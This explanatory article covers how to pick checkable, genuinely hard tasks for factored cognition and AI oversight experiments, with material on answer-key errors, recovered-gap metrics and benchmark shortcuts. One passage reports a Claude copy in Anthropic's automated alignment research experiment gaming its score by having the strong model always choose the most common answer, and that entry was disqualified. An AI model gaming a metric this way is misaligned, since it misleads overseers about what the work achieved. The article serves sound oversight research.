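# Choosing Tasks with Known Answers for Factored Cognition Experiments

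## What a decomposition experiment needs from its task

Factored cognition is the idea that many workers, each of whom sees only a small part of a problem, can together reach answers that none of them could reach alone. The non-profit research organisation Ought made this its main project in 2018. *Factored Cognition*, the page that introduces the project, starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. The person can look up and calculate a lot in that time, but couldn't answer, for example, a question about a branch of physics they have never met. Suppose the person can also hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who have 15 minutes each and whose answers arrive immediately, and that each copy has 100 copies of its own. With two rounds of this, 10,101 people do about 2,500 hours of work, though each spends at most 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know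 what such an arrangement could and could not do.

In an experiment, real workers, who may be people or language models, take the place of the copies. One worker receives the root question, which is the question the experiment is meant to answer. In the set-up Ought described in a May 2018 talk, this worker can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a different worker, who has the same options, and the answers go back to whoever asked. The questions form a tree, and its leaves are the questions that nobody splits further. Each worker also has a budget to divide among subquestions, which keeps the tree finite.

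Each worker is isolated from the others and knows only the question they received and the answers to the subquestions they asked. This isolation and the short time limit stop workers from building up an understanding of the problem that never appears in the record. A worker with limits on time, reading or how much they may write is called a bounded worker. Bounded workers can still handle long material, because a question can include a pointer, which is a reference to a text or list that the worker opens piece by piece.

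Arithmetic was the easiest example in Ought's talk. Take 4,312 × 2,786, and suppose that no worker can multiply four-digit numbers. The first worker splits each number into hundreds and a remainder, 43 and 12 for one, 27 and 86 for the other, and asks four subquestions:

- 43 × 27 (answer 1,161)
- 43 × 86 (answer 3,698)
- 12 × 27 (answer 324)
- 12 × 86 (answer 1,032)

The worker then adds the four products, counting the first in ten-thousands, the middle two in hundreds and the last in units, which gives 11,610,000 + 402,200 + 1,032 = 12,013,232. The worker who gets 43 × 27 doesn't know, or need to know, that it is part of a larger multiplication. If it is still too hard, that worker can split it the same way into 4 × 2, 4 × 7, 3 × 2 and 3 × 7.

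Researchers who study AI oversight have a practical reason to care whether this extends beyond arithmetic. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot perform such a task or take in enough of the material to judge how well an AI system performed it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human supervisor could reliably check for safety. If people could split the checking into pieces small enough for one person to handle, they could together supervise work that none of them could review alone.

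Christiano and colleagues built a training method on this hope. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of an AI model, the model learns to reproduce the team's answers, and copies of the improved model then help with harder questions. The method works only if a team can outperform its members, which is an empirical question. Ought later wrote that it should have defined factored cognition more carefully in the talk, as the question of whether and how people can break complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces. Showing that they can would not settle how to train a safe AI system on the result.

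### Splitting the answer or splitting the check

Ought's first experiments used factored generation, in which workers produce an answer by splitting the question and combining the answers to its parts. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, in which workers split up the job of judging existing answers. In Ought's example, a generation worker gets the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and has to return a list, while an evaluation worker has to say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same question.

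Ought gave several reasons for the switch. Rebuilding answers from fragments has little point where experts or AI systems can already produce good ones. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a finished Sudoku. Generation also needed extremely large trees for any task of interesting complexity, though evaluation trees turned out to grow large too. Finally, a tree that compares answers provides a ranking that can be used directly in training. A tree that generates answers only demonstrates good behaviour, so a model that cannot copy the demonstration exactly gets no indication of which near misses are better than others.

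For generation, the answer key (the recorded answers against which the experiment is scored) must contain the right answer, and someone must be able to recognise that answer when it is worded differently. Evaluation also needs a persuasive wrong answer, since a judge can reject a silly one without decomposing the question. Guessing is also more successful in evaluation, because a judge who picks blindly between two answers is right half the time, while a worker who has to list nouns gets almost none right by luck.

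### Floor, ceiling and recovered gap

A tree that answers 65% of its questions correctly may have done very well or achieved nothing. It depends on two other scores. The floor is the score of one bounded worker who attempts the root question without decomposition. The ceiling is the score of a capable worker with full access to the material and ample time. The recovered gap is the share of the distance between them that the tree covers:

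recovered gap = (tree − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 40%, the ceiling is 90% and the tree scores 65%, the tree has gained 25 of a possible 50 points, or half the gap. This fraction is 0 if the tree does only as well as one worker and 1 if it matches the ceiling. It is negative if splitting the question loses more than it gains.

The measure is adapted from the "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues introduced to study how well a strong model learns from a weaker one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the same fraction. In that setting, the floor is the weak model's own score and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on the labels of a much weaker model, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. A decomposition experiment uses the same arithmetic,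 but with the tree's score in place of the score of the strong model trained on weak labels.

The fraction is unreliable when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. Suppose the floor is 85% and the ceiling 90% on a test of 100 questions. A tree that gets 88 right has recovered 0.6 of the gap, and a tree that gets 86 right has recovered only 0.2, so two answers can turn an apparent failure into an apparent success. With the 50-point gap of the earlier example, the same two answers would move the result by 0.04. A task is therefore of little use if one worker can nearly do it alone or if the capable worker can't do it either, because the gap is small in both cases.

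A high recovered gap can also come from something other than the method under test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of its model Claude searched for better ways to train a strong model from a weak teacher, with the recovered gap as their score. Human researchers had reached 0.23, and the copies reached 0.97. But on mathematics problems, one copy exploited the fact that the most common answer was usually right by skipping the teacher and telling the strong model always to choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified this entry. The formula counts correct answers however they came about, so a task with such a shortcut could make a tree look good when the splitting contributed nothing.

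### Why success with a known procedure shows little

The multiplication tree works, which probably surprises no one. The general reason, given in Ought's talk, is that a tree of workers can run any algorithm, meaning any step-by-step procedure a computer could carry out. For example, workers can add up a long list by following one rule. A worker who receives the list asks someone else for the sum of everything after the first number, then adds the first number to the reply; a worker who receives an empty list answers zero. More elaborate programs need more rules, but a finite list of rules is enough to execute a programming language. By applying those rules one step at a time, workers can run any program written in that language.

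It follows, as Ought put it, that a tree fails because its workers didn't come up with the right program in short, separate pieces of work, even though the tree could have run it. So if the experimenter hands over the procedure, or if every worker learned it at school, the experiment mainly tests whether workers follow instructions.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides an unusually clean example, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that leading language models could write out the whole solution alone for up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell sharply beyond that. Meyerson and colleagues instead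 used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the overall strategy, and returned one move and the new position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer led by three votes. It completed all the moves without an error.

The voting explains most of this. If a single reply is right with probability p, and the winning answer needs a lead of k votes over a single rival, the vote picks the right move with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). At one error per thousand replies, a million unchecked moves would almost certainly contain a mistake. A lead of three votes raises the chance of a flawless run to about 99.9%, provided that errors on the same move are independent. That is a real finding about decomposition, because accumulating errors are an obvious way for a large tree to fail. It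 leaves the discovery of procedures untouched, and deliberately so: Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt to separate the ability to execute instructions from the ability to have insights. (The strategy was also the one that language models most often propose unprompted, which is what one would expect with such a famous puzzle.)

Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five artificial tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. A hand-written program stood in for the human and supplied every decomposition. The model learned the tasks nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers. They acknowledged that this gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

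The open question is therefore whether workers can find the procedure themselves. Ought proposed using the tree for that too. A worker first asks what approach to take to the problem, then asks for the result of applying it. With a bigger budget, workers can also ask how best to look for approaches. This may not work, because people seldom find a good approach in advance. They try something, learn from how it fails, and ask a better question next, perhaps hundreds of times. A worker with 15 minutes can do this only a few times, and receives what other workers learned only as short written answers.

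### The exercise from the middle of the book

The case Ought singled out as particularly challenging is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, given to workers who have not read the book. A normal reader would already have solved dozens of easier problems and picked up concepts and a feel for what tends to work. For example, the problem might ask for a proof that every group with p² elements, where p is a prime number, is commutative. A worker can look up what a group is in a few minutes, but nothing in the problem's wording suggests starting with the elements that commute with everything else, as a reader who has done the preceding exercises probably would.

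In the tree, something explicit has to replace this gradual learning. Ought said it was not clear how to do that. Its tentative idea was to have workers translate the relevant parts of the book into detailed, linked statements of meaning, so that other workers could later ask whether one statement implies another. Ought acknowledged in the talk that this resembles the early, rule-based style of AI research, which failed. It hoped to do better by accepting decompositions that would take far too much work to carry out, with the plan that a trained model would eventually approximate their results.

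That plan makes a failure hard to interpret. If a few dozen people can't solve the exercise, they have shown that a small tree is not enough, and defenders of the idea can reply that they always had vastly larger trees in mind. A success would be much more informative, because nobody could attribute it to a procedure supplied in advance. The difficulty also depends on the worker, and Ought was thinking of people. Language models have textbooks of this kind in their training data, and a current model would usually solve the exercise alone, so the exercise would no longer test decomposition.

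### Three demands

A task for these experiments must have a checkable answer. The questions that motivate the research often lack one, and Burns and colleagues note that correct labels will be missing wherever models exceed humans' ability to judge them. An experiment still needs correct labels, because without them researchers can't establish a floor or ceiling for performance, or tell a decomposition tree that works from one that produces confident mistakes.

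The task must also be difficult for one bounded worker. A task can be difficult just because it is long, like the Hanoi puzzle with its million moves, but that difficulty disappears once somebody writes down the rule. A better task stays difficult even when the worker has every instruction the experimenter could reasonably give, because the worker still has to work out what to ask.

Finally, the task should resemble natural questions, the ones people ask because they want to know the answer. Multiplication is easy to check and can be made as hard as needed, but success at it is little evidence that decomposition works for judging an economic policy. However, nobody can write an answer key for some natural questions, such as "Where should I go on vacation?", which was also on Ought's list of challenge problems.

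## Where the correct answers come from and how their errors distort results

An answer key can come from a program that generates each question together with its answer, from a formal or numerical check, from readers who have seen all the material, from experts, or from later events. These sources differ in cost and in the kinds of errors they produce. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found that several widely used test sets had wrong answers to a fifth or more of the questions examined. Error rates that high can hide a real effect of decomposition or create the appearance of one.

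### Five sources of an answer key

Generating questions and answers with a program takes the least work. The program assembles the material and computes the answer from the same data, so a thousand extra questions take almost no extra work. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) built long documents from short texts that people had already sorted into categories, and used a program to count the texts in each category. The program counts correctly, but one wrong label in the source data can make many answers wrong. Bertsch and colleagues therefore removed every text that two language models both misclassified, which was never more than 0.635% of a dataset.

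Larger errors arise when the program works from facts that someone or something else had to extract. Answers in MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, depend on picking the right facts about a patient as well as the right formula. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an audit of MedCalc, flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers (26.6%) as likely errors, and physicians agreed in all seven cases they reviewed. Rerunning the original program would not have exposed a mistake in its logic, a problem that *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) documents in other benchmarks. Estimating the error rate requires working a sample by hand or independently writing a second program.

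In Lean, a language for proofs that a computer checks step by step, an accepted proof does prove the statement as written, but the statement may not be what its writer meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found several problems whose meaning this had silently changed. Other statements had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in one benchmark. Finding such errors takes people who know both the mathematics and Lean, and their time is the main resource this kind of answer key requires.

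Software tests are a looser check. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that involve repairing real programs, and a model's repair counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three experts had vetted each task. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 tasks that a model had not solved consistently and found 59.4% of them flawed, so at least 16% of the full set is flawed. In one task, the tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the tests in these tasks passed incomplete repairs.

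For questions about a text, the answer key usually comes from agreement among people who have read all of it. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, built their key this way for $9.10 per question. On a sample of the questions, the majority answer of three new readers matched the key 93.5% of the time. If the new readers were always right, the key is wrong on 6.5% of the sample. The real error rate is lower if some of the mismatches were the new readers' mistakes, and higher if they misread the same questions as the first readers.

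Experts can judge questions that ordinary readers can't, but they are expensive and often rushed. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, offered $500,000 in prizes for very hard academic questions, an average of $200 for each of the 2,500 in the set, and sent about 13,000 candidate questions to expert reviewers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for literature research, compared the biology and chemistry answers with published research and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. This kind of test is slow but right for an expert answer key, because other people research the answers again with enough time to do it properly.

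Forecasting questions are settled by later events, so no worker can have seen the answer beforehand. The main drawback is the wait. The answer key is also unreliable when a question's wording doesn't fit what happened, for example if a company "releases" a product by the deadline but only to a few testers. If two people settle each question separately, their disagreements will show how often this happens. A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good a forecast was, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. Researchers therefore score probabilities over many questions, for example with the Brier score, which averages their squared errors.

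Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used one method to check several kinds of answer key. They gave about 21,000 questions to 114 models and looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to give the keyed answer. They flagged 5% of the questions they could analyse. The rate was under 1% for mathematics questions with numerical answers, 4% for science questions that two further experts had to answer correctly, and 21% for questions where a program had checked whether responses followed instructions. A flag is only a reason to recheck the question, because strong models sometimes choose the same tempting wrong answer.

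### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose that each question has k options, that workers choose the truly correct option with probability a, and that the key is wrong on a fraction e of the questions. Where the key is right, workers score a. Where it is wrong, a worker with the correct answer loses the point, and a worker with an incorrect answer gains it only by choosing the same incorrect option as the key. If wrong answers spread evenly over the k − 1 incorrect options, that happens with probability 1/(k − 1). Adding the two cases gives:

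measured accuracy ≈ a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e / (k − 1)

For a = 0.95, e = 0.06 and k = 4, this is 0.893 + 0.001 = 0.894. Workers who are right 95% of the time would score 89.4%, and a perfect worker would score 94%.

The formula is linear in a, with slope 1 − ek/(k − 1), which is 0.92 here. Every difference between two conditions therefore shrinks by 8%, and the experiment needs more questions to detect it. But the share of the gap that the tree recovers doesn't change, because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. With a true floor of 40%, a tree at 65% and a ceiling of 90%, the measured scores are 38.8%, 61.8% and 84.8%, and the tree still recovers half the gap.

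Errors in the key are often unevenly distributed, however. An ambiguous question can mislead workers in the same way it misled the annotators who wrote the key. Suppose the key is wrong on 6% of questions, and workers choose its wrong answer on 60% of those. If they answer 95% of the remaining questions correctly, the errors in the key raise their measured accuracy to 92.9%, although at most 91.7% of their answers are correct.

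This can distort the recovered gap when the key and the ceiling come from similar people. If the capable workers in the example above share every mistake in the key, while the key's errors still affect everyone else evenly, the measured ceiling becomes 96%, because the capable workers lose points only where they are wrong and the key is right. The tree then appears to recover 0.40 of the gap when it actually recovers 0.50, and it loses points for correct answers where the capable workers share the key's mistakes. Using a separate group of readers to measure the ceiling helps, but not if the question itself leads people to make the same mistake.

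Wrong answer keys can be useful for exposing contamination, meaning that a worker had already seen the question or its answer. On tests of which response people prefer, Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with suspect keys 78% of the time, while comparable models did so 38% of the time. They could not tell whether the model had trained on the test answers or its developers had tuned it too closely to such tests, but either would make its score a poor measure of its ability.

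### Why selecting hard questions makes the key worse

Experimenters want questions that one bounded worker gets wrong, and the obvious way to find them is to have such a worker try them. This also selects questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key, and a worker who answers in free text gets 80% right. The worker is marked wrong on 190 of the 950 questions with correct keys and on nearly all of the other 50, because even a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. If the experimenter keeps only the questions marked wrong, about 240 remain and 21% of them have a wrong key, up from 5%.

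Something like this probably happened with *Humanity's Last Exam*, because Phan and colleagues kept only questions that leading models had failed. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts re-examine all 2,500 questions, with models as a cross-check. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions needed only a better explanation, not a new answer. The corrections raised the scores of the models tested by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points overall. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%, so much of their apparent difficulty had come from errors in the questions or answers.

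The same thing happens with images. ImageNet-Hard collects images that recognition models tend to get wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates from human checks that about 36% of its labels are wrong. In a decomposition experiment, selecting questions this way makes the floor look low and limits how high the tree and the ceiling can score. The experimenter should therefore recheck the key after selecting the hard questions, preferably with people who haven't seen the original answers.

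Most audits can also miss wrong answer keys that models agree with. For *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, reviewers removed 5.3% of 69,168 test questions across 15 sets, with rates from 0.6% to 18.2% per set. They started from questions that at least one strong model had answered differently from the key, so they couldn't find a wrong key that all those models had matched. Such audits are especially likely to miss ambiguous questions.

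### What the answer format gives away

| Format | Chance of guessing right | Scoring | What the worker learns from the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | Automatic | The correct answer and one rival |
| Four options | 25% | Automatic | The correct answer and three rivals |
| Number | Near zero if it must be exact, higher with a tolerance | Automatic, once someone sets the tolerance | The kind of quantity wanted |
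| Free text | Near zero | A person or model compares it with the key | Only what the question contains |

On questions with k options, a worker who knows a fraction q of the answers and guesses the rest scores q + (1 − q)/k. With two options, a worker who knows 40% of the answers scores 70% and one who knows 60% scores 80%, so guessing halves the 20-point difference between them.

Numerical answers avoid most of this, but scoring them only as right or wrong is often too crude. Bertsch and colleagues scored each count as 0.75 raised to the power of its error, so an answer off by one earns 0.75 and one off by five earns 0.24. Because this also rewards lucky guesses near the true count, they calculated the score for simply guessing the number of texts divided by the number of categories. For quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, the size of the error on a logarithmic scale is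 a better measure.

Besides allowing guessing, answer options let a model recognise the correct answer instead of producing it, and they may contain clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, where chance would give 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it was right 41% of the time, against 10% by chance. A language model had written the additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that such options are easier to spot. An experimenter who asks a model for persuasive wrong answers should run the same test on them.

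These figures come from a specially trained model, which reached only 23% on MMLU-Pro without that training. Some success without the question is also harmless. *BenchMarker* (2026) notes that a model may infer the question from the options, which takes real knowledge. Still, ordinary models also do worse without the options. Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 20% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond that still made sense without options.

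For a tree, options also supply much of the decomposition, and finding a decomposition is what the experiment should test. To answer "Why did the captain turn back?" without options, workers must decide what to look for in a long story. With four proposed reasons, the first worker can ask others to search each chapter for evidence for each reason. Providing options matters less in factored evaluation, where the task is to judge proposed answers anyway.

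Free-text questions reveal the least about the correct answer, but responses to them are harder to score. Chandak and colleagues showed that even a small language model can grade almost as reliably as people if it has the correct answer to compare with. Models that graded without it agreed with people much less and mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. Each question also needs to have only one correct answer, apart from paraphrases. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of the questions because they were too vague without their answer options.

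### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose one worker's true accuracy is 60% and the tree's is 70%. Experimenters commonly want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, called 80% power, and a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. If each condition gets its own random questions, the number needed per condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

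The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A common version of the calculation, which pools the two accuracies when testing for no difference, gives 356. Because the calculation divides by the square of the difference in accuracy, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. That number also depends on the answer format. To distinguish workers who know 40% of the answers from workers who know 60%, an experiment needs about 95 questions per condition with free-text answers and about 290 with two options.

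For a language model, 356 questions are a small test. If people do the work and each tree takes five hours of labour, 356 trees take 1,780 hours, about a year of full-time work, not including the time needed to measure the floor and the ceiling. A human experiment with 30 trees can detect only very large effects, so a null result from it is weak evidence about decomposition.

The easiest improvement is to give both conditions the same questions and analyse the difference in scores on each one. Some questions are hard for everybody, and a paired comparison cancels out this shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain "free". If the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.5, the example needs about 177 questions instead of 353, so pairing halves the number of trees. However, the same worker shouldn't take part in both conditions on one question,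 because someone who has already tried it alone is no longer new to the material.

Averaging several attempts at each question also helps, because it removes some of the luck in a worker's result. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten in both conditions lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this kind of luck usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. Repeating a human tree takes as much work as running a new one, but the experimenter can still have several people attempt each question alone, which makes the estimate of the floor more precise.

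Many questions about one text provide less evidence than the same number spread over different texts. If one story is confusing, workers may miss all 20 questions about it, so these are not 20 independent tests. When Miller accounted for this grouping in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the margin of error was three times as large as when the questions were treated as independent. An experimenter with 100 trees should therefore spread them over many texts, even though this gives the people who write the key more to read.

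## Testing whether one limited worker could solve the task alone

A low floor, such as a score of 45%, may occur because the task needs more reading than one worker can do in the time allowed, because the questions are badly written, or because the worker was careless. Before attributing the score to the worker's limits, an experimenter can run a series of checks, starting with the easiest.

| What the worker gets | What a high score would mean |
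|---|---|
| The question and any answer options, but not the material | The worker already knew the answer, or the options give it away |
| The question and one fragment of the material | The answer lies in one place, so nobody has to combine anything |
| All the material, with the time limit planned for the experiment | The task fits within one worker's limits |
| All the material, but only a mechanical method, such as keyword search or eliminating answers of the wrong type | The question doesn't require understanding the text |
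| All the material and ample time | The question has an answer that informed people can find |

A task passes if workers score high on the last check and low on all the others. A low score tells us little if the worker is weak, because a model that reads badly will fail with any fragment. The worker in each check should therefore be at least as capable as the workers in the planned tree.

### How QuALITY makes hurried readers fail

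QuALITY, the reading test that cost $9.10 per question, includes nearly all of these checks. Pang and colleagues collected 381 texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Of these, 285 were stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. The rest were mainly magazine articles. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of whom had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten four-option questions about it. Writers earned bonuses for questions that careful readers could answer but most hurried readers could not.

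Five people attempted each question. They read the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose an answer. They received 20 cents for each correct answer, and one question in ten was there to catch people who weren't trying.

Three to five other people read the whole text without a time limit and answered all 20 questions about it, which took them nearly an hour. Pang and colleagues kept a question if more than half of the answers, including the writer's own, agreed and if most of these readers judged it answerable and unambiguous. That left 6,737 of 7,620 questions. The hard subset is the 3,360 that most of the hurried readers got wrong.

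The new readers who later checked the answer key agreed with it on 93.5% of questions overall, 97.0% of the easy ones and 89.1% of the hard ones. The hard questions are therefore still answerable, but the highest score to expect on them is about eight points lower. Some of that difference probably comes from ambiguous questions and wrong answers in the key, because selecting for difficulty also selects for these.

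QuALITY does less well on the check without the text. The best model that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model that also saw excerpts from the text scored 55.4%, only 12 points higher. Choosing the option that shared the most words with the text scored 26.6%, barely better than guessing.

### What failing in 45 seconds does not prove

With only five hurried readers per question, luck affects which questions count as hard. Suppose every hurried reader had an even chance of answering each question correctly. On about half of the questions, at least three of the five would answer wrong, and those questions would enter the hard subset. The five readers' average score on that subset would be about 31%, but new readers would average 50%. The floor must therefore come from people whose answers weren't used to select the questions.

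The time limit in the check should also match the one in the experiment. Nobody has proposed a tree of workers with 45 seconds each, and Ought's example gave them 15 minutes. But a longer limit may matter less than expected. Judging by the bonuses Pang and colleagues paid, hurried readers got about half of the questions right, and different participants in a later experiment did no better with five minutes per question.

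A reader can fail to answer a question in 45 seconds because the answer depends on details scattered through the story, or because it is in one paragraph that is hard to find. Pang and colleagues asked the untimed readers how much of the text each question required. For hard questions, 26.1% of the ratings were at least a third of the text, 55% were a long paragraph or two, and 19% were a sentence or two. For easy questions, a similar share (21.7%) were at least a third of the text. Agreement between readers was low (0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, they don't support the idea that most hard questions need information from all over the text.

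Pang and colleagues, however, concluded that the questions require reasoning over the full passage. They gave their models only the sentences most similar to the correct answer, up to 300 words. Even with this unfair help, the best model reached 78.3%, 15 points below people who had read everything. But models at the time were poor at reading comprehension, and the sentences that resemble an answer aren't always the ones that show it is correct.

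In a better test, someone who knows the answer would choose the most useful page and give it to a capable new reader with plenty of time. If the reader succeeds, the hard part is finding the page. A tree can do that by giving each page to a different worker and asking whether the answer is there. This parallel search is a legitimate use of many workers, but it is weak evidence that people can divide up a problem whose parts depend on each other.

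### Two-step questions with one-step answers

Multi-hop questions can also have this problem, even though they are meant to need several facts in sequence. The main version of HotpotQA, a large collection of such questions, supplies ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each question. Two are supposed to be necessary for the answer, and the other eight are distractors. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve in the Congo protects. The reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without reading about the reserve.

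*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) measured how often such shortcuts work. The paper's model read each paragraph separately and couldn't combine them. It scored 67 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, while the best systems of the time scored just under 70. People could take the shortcuts too. On 200 questions of the bonobo type, graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing.

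Min and colleagues then examined 100 of these questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both steps. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo example. Another 26 contained redundant information. For example, one asked about the founder of a named company and described him as the father of modern American shipbuilding, which was unnecessary because the company had only one founder. Eight were single-step questions, and the remaining four had wrong or ambiguous answers. Eliminating answers of the wrong type was often sufficient. The model still scored 52 when it saw only five words of each question, starting with "what", "who" or a similar word.

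Better distractors lost most of their effect once the model had trained on them. Min and colleagues replaced the original distractors with paragraphs that the model wrongly predicted would contain the answer, and its score fell from 67 to 47. After training on questions with the new distractors, it scored 60. A floor measured with an unpracticed worker can therefore be too low. If workers in the tree will have practice at the task, the worker who attempts it alone needs the same practice.

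In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent shortcuts while constructing the questions. They took simple questions from existing collections and linked them into chains of two to four steps wherever the answer to one appeared in another. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

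Their reasoning starts from p, the chance that a worker answers a step correctly given the previous answers, and r, the chance of answering it correctly without them. If the steps are independent, a worker who does all k steps succeeds with probability pᵏ, while one who attempts only the last step succeeds with probability r. With p = 0.9 and k = 4, doing every step succeeds 66% of the time, so if r is 0.7, a worker scores better by skipping the first three steps. In a good multi-hop question, r is well below pᵏ.

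To enforce this, Trivedi and colleagues deleted the earlier answer from each later question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and tested whether trained models could still answer it when given the correct paragraph and nine distractors. They discarded the questions that the models could reliably answer, which left only 26.5% of the later questions. They also discarded opening questions that models could answer without any paragraph, and made sure that the test questions shared no component questions, answers or supporting paragraphs with the training questions. They drew the distractors from paragraphs that answered other questions in the pool, so that a useful paragraph wouldn't stand out.

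A model restricted to one paragraph scored 32 on MuSiQue, compared with 65 on HotpotQA. It would have scored 59 on MuSiQue without the deletion test, and 85 with an ordinary random split between training and test questions. The filtering also made the questions harder for people, who scored 78 on MuSiQue and 84.5 on HotpotQA. But the gap between people and the one-paragraph model was more than twice as large on MuSiQue, at 46 points compared with 20.

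Some shortcuts remain even after this. *ConRAG* (2026) gives the example of the MuSiQue question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" The intended chain goes from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling, but a worker who only guesses that Giles died in the United Kingdom gets the same answer. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which language models have been trained on. The model that Trivedi and colleagues tested without the paragraphs scored below 5, but a current model would probably score far higher from memory.

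Even if MuSiQue passes these checks, it isn't a good test of whether workers can find a decomposition, because the wording of each question largely gives the steps away and the dataset includes them. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for instance, the model answers the published subquestions in order, with earlier answers filled into later subquestions, so the task tests how well it carries out a known procedure.

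Ought ran into a related difficulty with Complex Web Questions, a collection of questions that require workers to look up facts online. In 2019 it built a system around GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that split each question into subquestions, sent them to Google and combined the results. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly, which Ought called weak initial evidence that training language models to decompose might be promising. Ought reported no score for a single search with the undivided question, so it is unclear how much the splitting helped. It may have helped little on some questions. For example, an encyclopedia article on the River Shannon covers both steps of "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" because it gives the river's source and mouth. "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" is a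 better candidate, because a worker has to list the schools and then compare several dates.

### Sandwiching as a rule for choosing tasks

Research on AI oversight has a similar rule for choosing tasks. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed tasks on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give good medical advice, and they may not consult doctors or medical literature. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. In a decomposition experiment, the bounded worker corresponds to the non-expert and the fully informed worker to the expert.

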